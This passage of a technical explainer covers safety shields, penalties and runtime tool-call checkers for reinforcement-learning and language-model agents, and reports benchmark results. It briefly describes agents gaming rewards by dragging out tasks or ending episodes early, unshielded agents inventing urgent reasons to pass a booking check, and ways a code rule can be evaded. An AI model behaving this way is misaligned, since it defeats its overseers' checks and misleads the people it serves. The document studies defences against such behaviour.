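3. The last tree shows what could happen after a blocked action. If the vehicle keeps its speed, it will be at position 5 after one step, and even braking will then lead to a collision within two more steps.

The trees use only the model and the specification behind the shield, so they don't show harms that are missing from both, but reading them can help a person notice such a harm. A gardener who read that the robot must avoid "the middle of the flowerbed" would probably ask about the edge. A wrong label would be harder to spot, because the explanation would be based on the same label.

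### Penalising the harm as well

Designers can also make the harm unprofitable, so that the third premise no longer holds. Suppose the robot crushes 20 flowers in the middle of the bed and 8 at the edge, and loses a fixed number of points for each flower.

| Penalty per flower | Middle | Edge | Path | Best route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 9 | 7 | Middle |
| 0.2 | 6 | 7.4 | 7 | Edge |
| 0.3 | 4 | 6.6 | 7 | Path |

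The penalty has to be more than 0.25 per flower, or the robot will still take the edge route. It also has to depend on the flowers. A penalty for each blocked action would have no effect, because the shield never blocks the edge route.

A shield and a penalty can compensate for each other's weaknesses. The shield protects the middle of the flower bed from the first day, while the penalty discourages the robot from using the edge after it has crushed a few flowers there. *Safety Through Permissibility* (Politowicz, Mazumder and Liu, 2024) combines the two. Designers list only some of the unsafe actions, but the environment gives every unsafe action the lowest possible reward and ends the episode, which is supposed to teach the agent to avoid the unlisted ones too. This removes the incentive to exploit gaps in the list, but the agent may have to try an unlisted action before learning that it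 is unsafe.

Rewards and penalties meant to improve an agent's behaviour can also leave gaps for it to exploit. In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) explain that an agent rewarded for obeying a rule can earn more by dragging out its task. For example, an agent that has to stop at red lights also obeys the rule at every step without a red light. They therefore penalise violations instead. Penalties, however, can lead an agent to end episodes early to escape future ones. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a safety filter with penalties and adds two extra rewards, partly to prevent this.

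Setting the size of the penalties is also difficult when there are several rules. AIhub's *Combining MORL with restraining bolts to learn normative behaviour* (2025) reports that an earlier method needed trial and error to find the penalties, and the agent had to be retrained whenever a rule changed. A newer version treats each rule as a separate objective, and an algorithm can calculate penalties that respect the rules' order of priority. This calculation is feasible only for fairly small environments, so for a larger Pac-Man game, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler used a program that tries different penalties and keeps those that lead to acceptable behaviour. If the program's measure of acceptable behaviour leaves out a harm, that harm will go unpunished there too.

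## Masks and rules for language-model agents

A language model writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a program draws one token according to these probabilities. Developers turn the model into an agent by letting it write *tool calls*, short commands such as `cancel_order(5512)`. A program runs each call and adds the result to the text the model reads before it continues.

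Designers can restrict a language-model agent by masking tokens as it generates them or by checking each completed tool call before it runs. Token masks work like the masks in game-playing agents, while tool-call checkers work like post-shields but usually have much less information about the environment.

### Masking tokens

Software often needs output in an exact format, such as a database query. *Constrained decoding* enforces the format with a mask. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) describes a method in which a parser compares the text so far with a grammar and returns the tokens that may come next. The program then sets the probability of all other tokens to zero.

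The parser allows a token if some valid text begins with the output so far followed by that token, so the model can always complete a valid text. The allowed tokens are like the actions that keep an agent in the winning region of a safety game, but there is no opponent because the model writes all the remaining tokens itself.

This check ignores how likely a valid ending is. Suppose a form accepts only weekdays, and a model has to fill in when a parcel will arrive. For simplicity, assume each letter is a token. The model starts with T 90% of the time, nearly always to write "Tomorrow", and only 1% of those answers are "Tuesday" or "Thursday". It starts with F 10% of the time, and 90% of those answers are "Friday".

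| First letter | Probability | Chance of a valid ending | Product | Share with masking | Share among valid answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 90% | 9% |
| F | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 10% | 91% |

A weekday can begin with T or F, so the mask leaves the first step unchanged. After a T, it blocks the "o" of "Tomorrow", so the model has to write Tuesday or Thursday. The form therefore contains one of those days 90% of the time, although the unmasked model writes Friday ten times as often.

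*Conditioning* on a valid result means preserving the relative probabilities the model gives to its valid answers. The simplest way to do this is *rejection sampling*, which runs the unmasked model repeatedly until it produces a weekday. This would take about ten attempts on average, since 9.9% of answers are valid.

In general, conditioning gives a token t after the text x a probability proportional to

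p(t | x) · P(valid ending | x, t).

*Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) calls the second factor "expected future grammaticality". A mask replaces it with 1 whenever it is above zero.

An agent that trains with its mask can learn from the reward which first steps lead to bad results. Language models usually get their mask only after training, but *GrammarRL* (2026) trains the model with the mask on and rewards complete outputs.

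Other methods correct the probabilities without retraining the model. *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced ASAp, which starts as ordinary masking and lowers the probability of beginnings that led to invalid text in earlier samples. It gradually approaches the conditioned distribution, but this takes many samples.

Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, train a small model to estimate the missing factor. They collect 1,000 unmasked outputs for each grammar, record the parser's state at every token, and label each output as valid or invalid. The small model predicts the chance of a valid ending from the parser's state and the next token. On average, the corrected output was four to five times closer to the conditioned distribution than a plain mask's, measured by KL divergence. Generation took at most 1.25 times as long as with masking,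 while ASAp took up to 20 times as long. The format guarantee still holds, because the correction only reweights tokens that the mask allows.

### Does a fixed format make answers worse?

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, found that language models reasoned significantly worse when they had to answer in a fixed format, and that stricter formats generally did more damage. *The Format Tax* (2026) points to the prompt as the cause, rather than distortion from masking. In most of its tests of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, accuracy fell when the prompt asked for structured output, whether or not a mask enforced it. Letting the model reason freely first recovered most of the lost accuracy. Recent closed models seem to have overcome the problem.

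*Capacity, Not Format* (2026) likewise attributes the loss to making a model write formatted text before it has finished reasoning. Models with spare capacity lose nothing, but forcing a model to write a tool call before it can reason "can be catastrophic".

Masks can also improve results. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) reports that when the constraint matches the code the task requires, a small model benefits more than a large one.

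For an agent, it makes sense to leave the reasoning unmasked and apply the mask from the start of the tool call. The mask guarantees only the call's format, so a well-formed call can still delete the wrong customer's account.

### Checking each call before it runs

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language for rules with three main parts, an event, a condition and a response. For example, when an agent is about to transfer money and the recipient is not a family member, the program asks the user to confirm. Other responses can stop the agent, run a prepared action or have the model reconsider. Ordinary code evaluates the condition, so no language model has to judge the call.

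The researchers tested the rules on a code-writing agent with 750 risky instructions in 25 categories, such as posting sensitive files online. The agent tried to run 422 programs. In two categories, the programs did not contain the flaw that the instructions asked for. The rules flagged 333 of the other 364 programs, or 91%. The researchers reviewed the flagged programs and judged 58 of them, about one in six, harmless.

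The rules prevented a simulated household robot from doing any of the hazardous tasks, such as pouring water onto a laptop, but its success on safe tasks fell from 59% to 54%. Evaluating the conditions took 1 to 3 milliseconds, compared with 10 to 25 seconds for a typical run of the agent. Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks in the tests, so the results are weak evidence of how well the rules would work against dangers nobody has listed.

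### Rules about the order of calls

A shop's agent should identify a customer before it opens an order. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, built Agent-C to enforce rules of this kind:

1. Developers write the rule formally. Before the agent requests the details of an order, an earlier call must have identified the user, and that user must own the order.
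2. When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the record of earlier calls and looks up any facts the rule needs, such as the order's owner.
3. An *SMT solver*, a program that determines whether a set of logical and arithmetic statements can all be true together, checks whether some continuation of the record would satisfy every rule.
4. If none would, the call does not run, and the model generates another. After a fixed number of failures, Agent-C records an error message instead.

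The researchers compared Agent-C with AgentSpec and with DynaGuard, a language model that judges calls against a written policy. They used simulated customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline, plus 17 adversarial tasks for each in which a user asks for something forbidden. The table shows the shop results for the open-weight model Qwen3-32B. The times are averages over the ordinary shop and airline tasks.

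| Guard | Ordinary tasks without a violation | Ordinary tasks completed without a violation | Adversarial tasks with harm | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 26% | 14% | 333 s |
| DynaGuard | 77% | 10% | 20% | 494 s |
| AgentSpec | 84% | 37% | 2% | 409 s |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53% | 0% | 480 s |

Agent-C completed more tasks partly because the model could try another call immediately after a rejection. On the airline tasks, AgentSpec completed slightly more, 39% against Agent-C's 36%. More capable models also benefited from Agent-C. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caused the intended harm in 29% of the adversarial shop tasks without a guard and in none with Agent-C.

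Agent-C's perfect compliance score follows from its design, which blocks every call that would break the formal policy. The harm score is a more independent test because the researchers listed the harmful calls by hand. But seeing no harm in 17 tasks is consistent with a true harm rate of up to 16%, so the proof is stronger evidence than the test.

### When a language model does the checking

Some policies, such as a ban on offensive content, are hard to check with ordinary code. *SHIELDAGENT* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) uses one language-model agent to supervise another. GPT-4o extracts rules from policy documents and translates them into LTL. Before an action runs, ShieldAgent retrieves the relevant rules and uses searches, content-moderation services and specialised models to decide whether each rule's conditions are true. A program then checks the rules formally.

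Breaking a rule does not automatically block the action. Each rule has a learned weight, and a situation's probability is proportional to e raised to the sum of the weights of the rules it satisfies. ShieldAgent permits the action if

P(action taken) − P(action not taken) ≥ ε,

where designers can raise ε to make the guard stricter. Chen and colleagues chose these soft weights because some extracted rules may be inaccurate, and enforcing all of them absolutely could cause many false alarms. The drawback is that an action can break a correct rule and still pass if other rules outweigh it.

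The guard was tested on recorded runs of a web agent on six sites. Two kinds of attack provoked the unsafe runs, and the ranges in the table cover both. GuardAgent, one of the comparison systems, is another language model that writes and runs checking code.

| Guard | Accuracy | False alarms | Broken rules identified | Time per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with the full policy | 73–76% | 7–8% | 32% | 6–7 s |
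| GuardAgent | 81–85% | 11–14% | 56–70% | 59–62 s |
| ShieldAgent | 90–92% | 4–6% | 88–93% | 31–34 s |

The researchers also had ShieldAgent supervise a web agent. The share of completed tasks that followed the policy rose from 47% to 65% on a shopping site and from 23% to 51% on GitLab, a site for software projects. About half of the completed GitLab tasks still broke the policy, so ShieldAgent does not provide a shield's guarantee, although it is a better detector than the alternatives in the table.

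### Blocking without guidance

A checker that only blocks actions can leave the agent stuck. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a flight-booking task in which DynaGuard blocked 50 calls in a row, including harmless searches, because it wrongly applied a rule about customer confirmation. In another task, AgentSpec correctly blocked business-class bookings in 13 of 20 runs but offered no alternative, and five runs ended without any flight.

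MENTOR is the closest of these systems to a classical shield. Language models translate a company's manual into rules in linear temporal logic (LTL) and limits on the arguments of each call. An algorithm then turns the LTL rules into a game against the environment. It marks the calls that would break a rule immediately or make a later violation unavoidable, and the calls that bring the task closer to completion. When MENTOR blocks a call, it suggests a permitted one, such as checking the distance before booking a train.

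MENTOR can work like a post-shield, rejecting a finished tool call and explaining why in the text the agent reads next. With access to token probabilities, it can also work like a pre-shield, masking the names of forbidden tools and making useful calls more likely. It still checks the finished call, because arguments that are acceptable separately may be forbidden together.

Whether written feedback or a token mask works better depends on the agent. In one set of tasks, Llama 3.1 succeeded in all five attempts on 9% of the tasks with written feedback and 42% with the token mask. Qwen3 did so on 77% with written feedback and 37% with the token mask. Anand and colleagues found that written feedback works best for agents that can act on it.

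MENTOR raised the share of tasks on which GPT-5.4 mini succeeded in all five attempts from 62% to 77% in one set and from 21% to 40% in another, but agents still often failed. It added little delay. In one set, Gemma 4 took 0.75 seconds per call with MENTOR and 0.64 without it.

### What these checkers cannot assume

Unlike a classical shield, these checkers have no abstraction of their environment, because nobody can list everything that the internet or a company's customers might do. Agent-C does consider the future but requires only that *some* continuation obeys the rules, whereas a safety game requires the agent to succeed whatever the environment does.

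Suppose an agent must charge for every reservation before the session ends, but may charge only after the customer agrees. Agent-C would allow the agent to make the reservation first, because the customer might agree later. If the customer refuses, the agent can no longer satisfy both rules. A safety game would block the reservation until the customer had agreed.

Checking a whole plan in advance can reveal some of these conflicts. According to *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a system called CaMeLoT converts the agent's plan into a finite model and checks it against temporal rules before the agent takes its first step.

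The effects of a call can also depend on free text. The action "fly north" has a fixed meaning in a grid world, but a call that runs a program can do anything the program can. A rule that searches the code for a particular delete command will miss a program that deletes files another way.

An agent that writes free text can also satisfy a rule by making up information. In one of MENTOR's travel tasks, the booking tool rejected business class unless the agent gave an urgent reason, and unshielded agents often invented one. The tool has the kind of gap discussed in the previous section, because it accepts a reason that the agent supplies. MENTOR requires the reason to appear in the user's request.

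MENTOR uses a second language model to convert the free text of that request into facts for the rules. Errors in this conversion can disable the shield. In one set of tasks, Qwen3 succeeded in all three attempts at 80% of the tasks when GPT-4.1 converted the text, but at no more than 7% when any of five open-weight models without special training did. In another set, the choice of the second model made little difference.

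Rules written by a model can also introduce errors. Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 write rules from examples. One rule protected only the files named in the examples, and another banned all pouring, even to water a houseplant. The rules for code caught 87% of risky programs, and the rules for driving prevented violations in five of eight scenarios. Kamath and colleagues had more success with a shop policy. Rules written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same compliance and task completion as handwritten ones, but this was a single policy with clearly defined tools. *AgentLTL* (2026) avoids translation by having people write rules directly in terms of tools and their arguments.

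### Which guarantees survive

A token mask still guarantees a valid format if the grammar is correct and the output finishes before it hits a length limit.

Kamath and colleagues prove that Agent-C never runs a tool call that would make the formal rules impossible to satisfy, given the calls and facts recorded so far. The proof covers any model and any prompt, including one written by an attacker. It assumes that every call passes through the checker and that no other program changes the relevant data in the meantime. A rule such as "identify the customer before opening the order" is therefore nearly as strong as a classical safety rule.

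Rules about what must happen later are enforced less strictly. If the model stops before making a required call, Agent-C can only end the session with an error. MENTOR refuses to let the agent finish before it has met its obligations, but only up to a preset number of calls. Without a complete model of the environment, designers also can't guarantee that a safe action will always exist or prove that the shield blocks no more than necessary.

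None of this covers what the agent tells people. Even if a checker stops the agent from opening a stranger's order, the model can still make up the contents.

Designers should base the most important rules on what ordinary code can check, such as tool names, exact arguments and database records. A language model can evaluate conditions that code cannot, but a person should confirm an action before it runs if a mistake would be serious.
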